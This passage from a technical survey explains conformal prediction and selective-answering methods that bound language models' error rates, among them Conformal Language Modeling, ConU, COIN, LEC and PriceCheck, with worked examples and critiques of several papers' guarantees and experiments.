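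Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the method for any loss and for several thresholds at once. In their main example, a program that finds objects in photographs has three thresholds, and the method limits three kinds of error at once. The binomial p-value works only for losses of 0 or 1, but other formulas cover losses in between. The simplest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is much weaker. For 38 errors in 500, it gives a p-value of 0.56, while the binomial formula gives 0.04. Sometimes no threshold passes, so the developer cannot certify any of them.

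### Conformal risk control

Some questions have several right options, and a prediction set may contain only some of them. If a question asks which elements on a list are halogens, and the set includes three of the four halogens listed, a natural loss is the fraction missed, 0.25. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to such losses.

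They use a setting λ that makes the sets larger as it rises. The loss must never go up when λ does, and must never exceed some maximum B. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration questions, the method takes the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. As in split conformal prediction, this is a marginal guarantee.

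The second term treats the new question as if it had the worst possible loss. Suppose we knew the real losses for all n + 1 questions and chose the smallest λ that kept their average within α. That choice would not depend on which question was the new one, so by exchangeability the new question's expected loss would be at most α. The method's λ is at least as high, since it keeps the average within α even if the new question has the worst possible loss. A higher λ cannot increase the loss, so the new question's expected loss is still at most α.

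For 500 questions, α = 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the average calibration loss must be at most 9.82%. If each loss is either 0 or 1, this allows 49 misses, and the threshold is the same as in split conformal prediction, the 451st score.

The condition that the loss never goes up rules out some important cases. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it might give ten answers, one of them wrong. At 0.9 it might give only two, including the same wrong one, which raises the error rate among answers given from 10% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise like this, the true risk of their method can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. Learn Then Test does not need the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to losses that don't meet it.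 One of its results adds an error term to the guarantee, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

### Multiple-choice tests of language models

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied split conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. They used four-option questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, to make them more stable. For each subject, they set α = 0.1, calibrated on half the questions and tested on the other half, over 100 random splits.

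Coverage reached 90% on average in every subject. The average set contained 2.4 options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would have given about 3.6, so in formal logic the guarantee held but the sets excluded almost nothing. Accepting 80% coverage reduced the averages to 1.6 in marketing and 3.2 in formal logic, and random scores would also have given 3.2. The model's first choice was right more often when the set was small, so a developer could still use set size as a warning and send questions with large sets to a person.

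Some of the calibration sets had only about 50 questions. With sets that small, coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and Kumar and colleagues caution that individual splits can miss the target. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, which breaks the exchangeability assumption, coverage fell to about 83%.

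*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found similar coverage in a larger test, with five tasks of 10,000 six-option questions each, half of them for calibration. Every model's average coverage was above 90%, and the lowest result for any model on any task was 89.56%. Some models had larger sets than less accurate models did. This can happen because accuracy depends only on a model's first choice, while set size also depends on how much probability it gives the other options.

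*Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) tested the method on more than 10,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on its six-level scale of truthfulness. Two small open-weight models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, chose among the six ratings, with a target of 90% marginal coverage. When the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets were small enough to help a human fact-checker. Without the article, a typical set contained both true and false ratings. Such a set can meet the coverage target and still leave the reader unsure whether to believe the claim. A leading model might need less help from the article than these small models did.

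A prediction set can also serve as an intermediate step. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the set and asks the model the question again with only the remaining ones. The model then has fewer wrong options to choose from, but it can't recover a right answer that the first step removed, so with 90% coverage, at most about 90% of the final answers can be right.

### Why free text breaks the method

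Ye and colleagues' benchmark includes two tasks that normally call for free text: replying in a dialogue and summarising a document. Ye and colleagues turned both into multiple-choice questions because the randomness of generated text made uncertainty hard to measure reproducibly. But a model that can pick a good summary from a list may still write a bad one.

With free text, a developer can still carry out the calibration steps. A program can compute the model's probability for each calibration question's reference answer and use the score at the required rank as the threshold. For a new question, however, the program has to find every string that scores no worse than the threshold, which may be extremely low because a model often gives little probability to the exact wording of a reference answer. If the threshold were a probability of one in a billion, as many as a billion strings could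 pass, and the program would have to find them among all the strings the model could write. Quach and colleagues point out that Learn Then Test has the same problem if its threshold filters a list of every possible answer, so they instead use its thresholds to control how the program samples answers.

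## Sampling a set of answers until one is likely right, 2023–2026

Conformal Language Modeling (Quach et al., 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling answers from the model one at a time until a score for the whole set passes a threshold.

### Draw, reject, stop

For each question, the program repeats three steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
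3. Stop if the set's score is high enough or the program has drawn the maximum number of samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

The quality score is the probability the model assigns to the answer, adjusted slightly for length. In the fluorine example, "Henri Moissan" scores 0.60 and "Humphry Davy" 0.23. Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts and about 0.67 for "Moissan" and "Henri Moissan". The set's score can be the number of samples drawn so far, the best quality score in the set or the sum of the quality scores.

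Suppose the program uses the sum, and the thresholds are 0.05 for quality, 0.5 for similarity and 0.8 for the set.

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Decision | Set's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humphry Davy | 0.23 | add | 0.23 |
| 2 | Humphry Davy | 0.23 | reject as duplicate | 0.23 |
| 3 | Otto Hahn | 0.01 | reject as weak | 0.23 |
| 4 | Henri Moissan | 0.60 | add and stop | 0.83 |

The user sees two names after four draws. If the program used the best score instead, with a threshold of 0.5, it would stop the first time it drew "Henri Moissan". On a question where the model spreads its probability over many answers, the program would draw for longer under either rule.

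### Calibrating three thresholds at once

Ten possible values for each threshold give 1,000 combinations. Learn Then Test can test them all, but with δ = 5% the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.00005 or less from each. Quach and colleagues use a less wasteful procedure, Pareto testing, which sets aside part of the calibration data to choose a good order for the tests. The program uses that part to measure how often each combination misses and how efficient it is in samples and set size. It drops every combination that another one beats on both counts and sorts the rest from safest to riskiest. It then runs fixed-sequence testing on the remaining calibration questions.

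The thresholds produce a miss when the final set contains no admissible answer, even if the program drew one and then rejected it. The guarantee covers every combination of thresholds that passes, so the developer can choose any of them. Quach and colleagues choose the one that minimizes the sum of the average set size and the share of samples drawn after the first right answer.

The chosen thresholds then guarantee coverage with high probability. The proof requires independent questions, so it does not apply to the later turns of a conversation, where each question depends on the one before.

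Sometimes no combination passes, and the method returns no thresholds. A multiple-choice program could show all four options instead, but free text has no such fallback. With 500 questions in the final test, α = 10% and δ = 5%, a combination passes only if at most 38 sets miss. If the model produced no admissible answer to 40 of those questions within the maximum number of samples, every combination would fail.

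### Why more samples may not help

Quach and colleagues give a toy case in which every sample has the same known probability p of being right, independently of the others. After k samples, the set contains a right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The number of samples needed is therefore

k = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − p)⌉

With p = 0.3 and α = 10%, this is 6.46 rounded up, or seven samples, which give 91.8% coverage.

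Suppose instead that p is 0.6 for half the questions and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, so a developer who measured only how often the first answer is right could not tell the two cases apart.

| Samples | Coverage if p is always 0.3 | Coverage if p is 0.6 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 7 | 92% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

In the second case, coverage never exceeds 50%, however many samples the program draws. Half the questions always end in a sampling failure, meaning that none of the sampled answers is admissible. The coverage ceiling is the share of questions with at least one admissible sample, because rejecting or reordering samples can't add a right answer.

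The cap on samples therefore limits which target error rates a developer can meet. With 20 samples, the lowest reachable error rate in the second case is 50%. A single sample already meets any target above 70%. Raising the cap requires more computation and helps with questions the model answers correctly once in 50 tries, but not with those it never gets right.

### The test on trivia questions

Quach and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled up to 20 answers per question from LLaMA-13B and accepted only exact matches with a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. They prove that the guarantee still holds under such a strict rule, because a rule that errs only by rejecting right answers cannot understate the error rate.

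They ran 100 trials with δ = 5%. In each trial, they split 14,669 questions at random, using 10% to order the combinations, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. The average miss rate often came close to the target but never exceeded it.

Quach and colleagues compared set sizes by averaging over all error targets that were neither trivial nor out of reach. Using either the best score or the sum of scores to decide when to stop gave sets less than half as large as those of a baseline that draws a fixed number of answers and keeps them all, including duplicates. When they removed the duplicates, the baseline's sets were similar in size. Using the model's probabilities still reduced the number of samples, because the program could stop early on easy questions.

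They also tried the method on news summaries and chest X-ray reports. For these longer texts, the plain baseline produced sets of comparable size, but stopping on the best score wasted fewer samples.

### Fewer answers to grade

Calibrating the method in Conformal Language Modeling requires labeling a fixed number of sampled answers to each calibration question as correct or incorrect. With 500 questions and 20 samples each, that is 10,000 labels. A string comparison can produce them for trivia, but a doctor may need to label medical reports.

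Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduced this cost with a method called SCOPE-Gen. It draws all the samples first, then prunes the weak ones and finally the near-duplicates. A right answer has to survive each stage, so the final coverage is a product:

coverage = P(a right answer is drawn) × P(one survives the first pruning) × P(one survives the second)

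where each survival probability is conditional on a right answer having reached that stage. A developer can thus calibrate each stage separately by split conformal prediction. For 90% coverage with equal shares, each stage may lose the last right answer at most 3.45% of the time, since 0.9655³ is 0.9.

Calibrating the first stage requires only the position of the first right answer, so the grader can stop there. If 60% of samples are right, the grader checks an average of 1.7 answers per question instead of 20. The reduction is smallest on the questions the model most often gets wrong, where a right answer may come late or never. The drawback is that the developer gets a marginal guarantee rather than a high-probability one.

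### Scoring by agreement

The stopping rules that performed best for Quach and colleagues use token probabilities, which many companies do not reveal for their models. Three methods from 2024 need only the text of the answers and score each answer mainly by how well it agrees with the other samples.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction only needs answers to be ranked, so their method, LofreeCP, uses 20 or 30. But with 20 samples, a dozen answers may appear once each, and a threshold on frequency alone has to keep all of them or none. LofreeCP breaks these ties using how varied the samples for the question are and how similar each answer is to the most frequent one. In a test on TriviaQA with a 20% error target, this reduced the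 average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

LofreeCP usually gave slightly smaller sets than Conformal Language Modeling. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B and a 25% error target, its sets averaged 1.43 answers, against 1.55 for Conformal Language Modeling. But on WebQuestions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine, its sets were larger with a 35% target, at 5.33 answers against 4.54.

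ConU (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first groups the sampled answers by meaning. It then scores each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning and by the answer's similarity to the other groups, giving larger groups more weight. With a 10% error target and ten samples per question, coverage was at least 90.19% for all seven models on all four datasets. Average set size ranged from 1.03 answers for LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA to 4.28 for LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions.

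Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample then Identify*, also calibrated how many samples to draw. Their method, TRON, records how many samples each calibration question needed before a right answer appeared, and takes the value at the usual conformal rank for a risk level α. For a new question, TRON draws that many samples and keeps those whose meaning occurs often enough to pass a second threshold, which has its own risk level, β. The total error rate is at most α + β − αβ, which is 19% if both are 10%. In tests with eight models on questions about videos, error rates stayed within the limits.

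### Questions with no right sample

The coverage these methods guarantee depends on how they handle questions for which no sampled answer is correct. LofreeCP gives such a calibration question an infinitely bad score, so it counts as a miss. If the share of these questions exceeds the target error rate α, the threshold becomes infinite, and the method keeps every sampled answer but may still miss its target. Su and colleagues therefore chose target error rates to suit each model and dataset. The strictest they used for Vicuna-7B on WebQuestions was 57.5%.

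ConU instead requires every calibration question to have at least one right answer among its samples, and assumes the same of every new question. To justify this assumption, Wang, Duan and colleagues argue that if sampling produces a right answer for all N calibration questions, then by exchangeability the probability that it fails to do so for a new question is at most 1/(N + 1).

The argument fails if a developer meets the requirement by dropping questions. Suppose the model produces no right answer for 300 of 1,000 calibration questions, and the developer discards them. The formula gives a failure probability of at most 1/701, or 0.14%, for the next question, but the true rate is about 30%. The remaining 700 questions are no longer exchangeable with a new one, because the developer kept only questions with a right sample. The developer can't screen a new question this way without knowing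 its answer.

A 90% guarantee then applies only to the 70% of questions for which sampling succeeds. On the other 30%, coverage is zero, so the overall figure is

0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

A smaller failure rate reduces coverage less. If sampling fails on 5% of questions, overall coverage is 85.5%, and the developer could restore it to 90% by aiming for 94.7% on the rest. If sampling fails on more than 10% of questions, overall coverage cannot reach 90%.

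ConU's results suggest that the difference is large in practice. With a 1% error target, coverage exceeded 99% for every model and dataset, even though LLaMA-2-7B's most likely answer was right on only 38% of the medical exam questions. Ten samples from such a weak model would be unlikely to include a right answer 99% of the time, unless the test excluded questions for which no sample was right or the grading was lenient. Wang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require a way to check whether the samples include a right answer.

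TRON no longer assumes that a fixed number of samples is enough, but it also requires a right answer for every calibration question. In the example where p is 0.6 for half the questions and 0 for the rest, discarding the questions where p is 0 would lead TRON to draw three samples, since three are enough for 93.6% of the remaining questions. Its first stage would then cover only 47% of all questions, despite a 90% guarantee. If the developer kept the discarded questions and recorded their number of draws as infinite, the required number of samples would also be infinite, showing that the target was impossible. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to handle such questions explicitly.

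### One threshold in place of three

Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, returned to the original idea with a simpler rule. Their program draws answers until the best quality score passes a single threshold, then removes exact duplicates. They choose the threshold using a version of conformal risk control with looser assumptions. A higher threshold must improve outputs on average, in a suitable sense, but need not improve every one. They argue that calibrating several filters on separate portions of the data, each with its own safety margin, makes the answer sets larger than necessary.

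In a repeat of the TriviaQA test with LLaMA-13B and 20 samples per question, Conf-Gen returned smaller sets than Conformal Language Modeling for coverage targets from 62% to 84%, and so needed fewer calls to the model. Some of this gain probably comes from Conf-Gen's weaker, marginal guarantee, which needs a smaller allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

At targets of 85% and above, Conf-Gen's threshold became infinite, and the program returned every distinct answer among the 20 samples. By the method's formula, this happens only when fewer than about 85% of calibration questions have a right answer among their samples. The theorem still holds if the developer adds an "abstain" marker to the set and counts it as admissible, but then it guarantees nothing about the answers. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that the older method avoided this problem, which they attribute to its extra filters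 and how it tunes them.

They also tried preventing the model from repeating an earlier answer, but this made the sets longer than either ordinary sampling or the older method did. The first answer was often right, and most questions had few right answers, so forcing the model to give different answers mainly added wrong ones.

### What a set is worth to its reader

A reader who receives the names Davy and Moissan doesn't know which is right. If every set has two names, 90% of sets include exactly one right name, and the rest include none, a reader who picks by coin toss will be right 45% of the time. A model's first answer may well be right more often.

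Choosing the member with the best score is more sensible, but it recovers little of the coverage in ConU's results. For Mistral-7B on the medical exam questions, sets averaging 4.2 answers had 90.7% coverage. The best-scoring member was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the model's most likely answer. Across five models and three datasets, choosing this way raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. To gain much more from a set, the reader needs some other way to recognise the right answer.

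That makes sets most useful where checking a candidate is much easier than thinking of one. A historian can look up four chemists in a few minutes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel, could try several plans in a simulation and let the user choose which one to carry out. In their test of web tasks, where another language model judged success, a single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. With sets averaging fewer than two attempts, the guaranteed chance that at least one succeeded rose above 65%, and with larger sets it rose to nearly 80%.

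Checking takes longer when the answers are long. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the program stopped after three drafts of a chest X-ray report because the third met the admission rule. That draft mentioned scarring but placed it in the wrong lung. A radiologist would have had to check all three drafts against the image and still correct the best one.

Set size can serve as a warning here too, but coverage can differ between sets of different sizes. When Su and colleagues ran Conformal Language Modeling on WebQuestions with a 35% error target, overall coverage was 65.3%, as intended, but it was 50.5% in the worst group of sets of similar size. LofreeCP's coverage was more even, with 61.1% in its worst group. With a 45% error target on TriviaQA, however, LofreeCP's sets averaged 0.66 answers, so at least a third of them were empty.

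These experiments measured coverage, set size and cost, but did not test whether people make better decisions with a set than with a single answer. If all ten samples name Davy, the set may contain only Davy. Such a set is especially easy to misread as an ordinary answer with a 90% guarantee. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a person who acts only on one-name sets has no proven limit on how often those names are wrong.

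## Answering only when the error rate can be bounded, 2024–2026

In selective answering, a system gives one answer when a score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The developer uses calibration questions to set the threshold, with the aim of keeping the error rate within a limit.

That limit can apply to either of two error rates. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 50 wrong. Only 5% of the questions asked got a wrong answer, but 25% of the answers given are wrong. The two rates are related by

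wrong answers per question asked = error rate among answers given × share of questions answered

A system can therefore lower the first rate by declining questions at random, which does nothing for the second.

### Limiting wrong answers per question asked

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the first rate. In their tests, Google's Gemini Pro wrote one answer at temperature zero and ten more at temperature 0.9. They then asked the same model which of the ten matched the temperature-zero answer, and used the number of matches as the confidence score. The matching prompt included the question, because "London" and "Paris" should count as a match if the user asked for any European capital.

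The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss on a question never goes up, as conformal risk control requires. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 10%, the developer takes the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most 99 wrong answers. On average over calibration sets, at most 10% of new questions will then get a wrong answer.

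On a dataset with many long answers, the system could decline fewer questions when it scored answers by match count than when it scored them by probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores worked about equally well.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their admission rules by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. On the longer answers, a common word-overlap rule made 45 mistakes, while a similarity rating by the model itself made four. They use a conformal argument to conclude that measuring with this rating underestimates the error rate by at most five percentage points on average, so a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%.

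The guarantee only weakly limits the error rate among the answers the user sees. If the system answered only 200 of the 1,000 calibration questions, 99 of those answers could be wrong.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects trustworthy answers from a batch while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those selected. The developer trains a model to predict whether an answer will meet the admission rule. A program then compares each new answer's predicted score with those in the calibration set to decide which answers to select.

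Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, instead set one threshold in advance, which then applies to every new question. Their method has three steps:

1. For each candidate threshold, count the calibration answers that pass and how many of them are wrong.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among passing answers, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound.
3. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α, provided that every stricter threshold also passes.

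This invented example uses 1,000 calibration questions, α = 10% and δ = 5%. The score is semantic entropy, so lower is better.

| Highest entropy accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 1.0 bits | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 1.5 bits | 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| 2.0 bits | 700 | 77 | 11.0% | 13.1% |

The developer chooses an entropy threshold of 1.5 bits. The ten sampled answers to the fluorine question had an entropy of 1.16 bits, so the system would answer "Henri Moissan". It would decline about half of all questions. If the questions are independent draws from one source, the true error rate among the answers given is at most 10% for 95% of calibration sets.

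The third step is fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction for the number of thresholds but depends on where the sequence starts. If the strictest threshold accepts only one answer, and it is right, the upper bound is still 95%, so the search stops immediately. Even with no errors, the bound cannot fall to 10% until a threshold accepts 29 answers. Semantic entropy often avoids this problem because every question on which all samples agree has an entropy of zero, so the first threshold accepts them all together. With a score that rarely produces ties, the developer needs to fix a later starting point in advance, which the rule Wang and colleagues print doesn't include.

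### COIN's tests

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on five open-weight language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 random splits of each dataset. On TriviaQA, they accepted an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.7. These are the error rates among answers given for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Target | Half the questions used for calibration | One tenth used for calibration |
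|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 19% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| 23% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

The error rate stayed below the target in every case. It was lower with less calibration data because the confidence bound then includes a larger margin, which requires a stricter threshold.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers at a 15% target error rate, while Conformal Alignment kept 49%. On TriviaQA, COIN's lead reached 40 percentage points at a 19% target.

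These figures probably overstate the difference, because a method scored zero on any split where its test error exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment limits only the average error rate, so it should exceed the target on some splits even when it works as intended. For Vicuna-13B at a 25% target, COIN kept 92% of right answers with Hoeffding's bound and 79% with Clopper–Pearson, although Hoeffding's bound is looser and can't allow a more permissive threshold. Scoring failed splits as zero would explain this result too.

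### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Tightening the threshold can raise the error rate among the answers given, because it can remove correct answers while leaving a confident mistake. For instance, if all ten samples wrongly name Davy, their entropy is zero, so an entropy threshold can exclude that answer only if the model declines every question.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this undermines a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which uses binary search to find the threshold. Binary search assumes that every threshold on one side of a failing one also fails. COIN's tests don't need the error rate to fall steadily, but a few confident mistakes at the strictest thresholds can stop the sequence of tests early.

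*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a method that avoids early stopping. CIC uses the same confidence bounds as COIN, but its theorem applies the Bonferroni correction to thresholds fixed in advance, so the program can skip thresholds that fail and choose the loosest one that passes. With 20 thresholds, a 10% error target requires at least 57 accepted answers with no errors, compared with 29 without the correction.

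Dong and Shinnou's experiments used a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. The program tested every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and kept the loosest that passed. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but their published algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, as that method requires.

With a 10% target error rate and the Clopper–Pearson bound, all seven models had average error rates between 8.6% and 9.2% on the TriviaQA questions they answered. The share of questions answered ranged from 52% for Qwen2.5-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. At a 5% target, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold in all 100 splits for four models, while the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any split for six of the seven.

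These results might look worse under a stricter admission rule. Dong and Shinnou required a sentence similarity of only 0.6, and Qwen2.5-3B got 16% of all questions wrong. Under Kotte's exact-match rule, a group of models that included Qwen2.5-3B had an average error rate of 44% on the same benchmark.

### Trading a firm guarantee for more answers

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, aim for a marginal guarantee, which needs a smaller safety margin than a high-probability one. Each accepted answer adds 1 − α to a running total if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right. At α = 10%, nine right answers offset one wrong one. The error rate among answers given is at most α exactly when the expected total is zero or less. LEC uses the loosest threshold at which the total over the calibration set is −1 or lower.

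Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration answers pass a threshold, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The methods allow very different numbers of errors among those 500:

| Method | Error rate it limits | Intended guarantee | Wrong answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | per question asked | marginal | 99 |
| LEC | among answers given | marginal | 49 |
| COIN, Clopper–Pearson | among answers given | high-probability | 38 |
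| COIN, Hoeffding | among answers given | high-probability | 22 |

On TriviaQA, LEC kept about 9% more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds. LEC can also calibrate two models together, so that questions go to the second when the first is too uncertain. The limit then applies to the error rate of the whole system.

But LEC's theorem is false, so its guarantee doesn't hold in general. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, which has the same lead author as the LEC paper, constructed a case with 25 calibration questions and a 20% target in which LEC's true error rate is 20.8%. The running total goes up and down as the threshold loosens, and the loosest passing threshold is often one where the calibration set happened to contain few errors. The excess in this example is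 small, and there are very few calibration questions.

Their repair, SC-LEC, starts from a "safe anchor", a threshold whose error rate is well below the target on separate data. Final calibration can loosen the anchor by at most h further calibration answers. With n calibration questions, a new question falls among those extra answers with probability at most h/(n + 1). If all such answers were wrong, they would add (1 − α)h/(n + 1) to the expected total per question. The anchor must have enough in reserve to cover this:

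(1 − α) × h / (n + 1) ≤ η

where η is the share of questions the anchor answers, multiplied by the gap between α and its error rate. This leaves out a small correction for calibration sets on which the anchor itself fails. An anchor that answers 60% of questions with a 7% error rate has a reserve of 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.078 against a 20% target. With 999 calibration questions, h can be at most 97.

The repaired method, SC-LEC, leaves many more hard questions unanswered than LEC does. At a 20% target error rate on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 39% of questions with SC-LEC and 64% with LEC, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% and 35%. Learn Then Test, an older method that gives a high-probability guarantee, allowed more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons. Developers therefore have little reason to choose SC-LEC, which gives only a marginal guarantee, over Learn Then Test.

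Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, propose A-CRC-QA, which uses LEC's running total but requires it to be low enough at every stricter threshold as well. They prove that the error rate among answers given is at most α in the limit, as the calibration set grows without end, provided that the system continues to answer some share of questions. They give up the guarantee for calibration sets of any fixed size, so the theorem doesn't limit the error rate for a set of 500.

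They tested the method on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, with a target error rate of 15%. On average across two models, the method answered 46% of questions with an error rate of 14.3%, and exceeded the target on about 13% of random splits. Using a Clopper–Pearson threshold instead, the models answered 39% of questions and exceeded the target on 2.5% of splits. With only 100 calibration questions, the new method exceeded the target on 26% of splits.

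These figures warrant caution for two reasons. Taken literally, the printed rule can never pass at a threshold that accepts only one answer, so without ties it would decline every question. The results also conflict with each other. Without the condition on stricter thresholds, the method should behave almost exactly like LEC, since the two then require totals of about −0.85 and −1. But Lin and Dong report that this version exceeded the target on 65% of splits, while LEC did so on about 26%.

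### Checking an answer by solving the problem again

Better checks on each answer can also let a system answer more questions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built PriceCheck, which combines automatic checks that need no reference answer. One check solves the problem again from scratch and looks for the same result. Another has a model write reasoning that leads to the proposed answer, then tests whether a second model can recover the answer from that reasoning.

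They measured how often each check agreed with right and wrong answers. New solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 80% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. When they asked the model that wrote each answer whether it was correct, the check passed 73% of right answers but also 55% of wrong ones.

A rule then combines the checks. For example, the program may solve the problem repeatedly, giving the proposed answer once three solutions agree with it and declining once three disagree. Lee and colleagues fixed 23 such rules in advance and tested each on calibration answers with the binomial formula from Learn Then Test, at significance level δ/23. Among the rules that passed, they used the one that answered most often. This calibration still requires reference answers, although the checks themselves do not.

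The test data were 2,326 answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, written by five fine-tuned versions of one model. Of these answers, 99 (4.3%) were wrong. At a target error rate of 1.5%, PriceCheck gave 76% of the answers on average and stayed below the target on all 15 splits. The best alternative, another language model acting as a judge, gave 72%. Neither measure of the models' own confidence passed on any split at any target, although both ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance.

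Such strict targets require many calibration answers. With 23 rules and δ = 5%, a rule needs at least 406 accepted answers with no errors to certify an error rate of at most 1.5%, and 1,224 to certify 0.5%. Ten of the 15 splits used about half of the 2,326 answers for calibration, too few to certify 0.5%. PriceCheck reached that target on only five splits.

The binomial test also assumes independent answers, but this pool contains up to five answers to the same problem. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the bounds widened, but PriceCheck still did better than a trained scoring model.

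This method suits mathematics because solving a problem again can expose an error in the working. For a question like the one about fluorine, solving it again only means asking the model again, and a model that has learned the wrong chemist's name will probably repeat it.

### The minimum abstention rate

A system that gets too many questions wrong has to decline some of them, whatever score or bound the developer uses. Kotte calculates the smallest possible share. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and d the share of questions it declines. Each declined question removes at most one error, so

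wrong answers per question asked ≥ μ − d

wrong answers per question asked ≤ α(1 − d), to meet the target

d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α), by combining the two

Kotte's average error rate on TriviaQA was 44.1%. To keep errors to α = 10% of the answers given, a system with that error rate would have to decline at least 0.341/0.9, or 37.9%, of the questions. For example, if it would get 441 of 1,000 questions wrong and declined 379 of those, it would give 621 answers with 62 wrong, just under 10%. For Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google, the error rate was 80.4% and the minimum is 78.2%.

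A limit on wrong answers per question asked is easier to meet, because the system only has to decline μ − α of the questions, or 34.1% for TriviaQA. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 659 and get 100 of those wrong, an error rate of 15.2% among answers given.

Stronger models need to decline far fewer questions. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong, so about 13% of its full answers are wrong. To bring that down to 10%, it would have to decline at least 3.5% of the questions it now answers, and to reach 1%, at least about 12%.

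### The cost of a poor score

The minimum assumes a perfect score, one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a weaker score can only split the answers to the 1,000 TriviaQA questions into a high group of 400, with 40 wrong, and a low group of 600, with 401 wrong. To meet the 10% target, the system has to decline the whole low group, which is 60% of the questions and includes 199 right answers. With a random score, the error rate would stay at about 44% at every threshold, so the system could meet the target only by declining everything.

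Kotte calls the excess caused by poor ranking the "ordering gap". On TriviaQA, the agreement score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.6 for scores based on token probabilities. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and any system that could be certified with a combination could also be certified with a single score.

Even a good system can decline far more answers than the minimum needed to meet its error target. PriceCheck had an error rate of 4.26% and a target of 1.5%, so it needed to decline at least 2.8% of answers. It declined 24%, because its checks were imperfect and its test had to allow for chance.

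### How many systems Kotte could certify

Kotte tested 179 combinations of model, dataset and score at four targets from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The tasks included question answering, classification and extracting data from text. For each configuration, Kotte used three different bounds to look for a threshold at δ = 10%.

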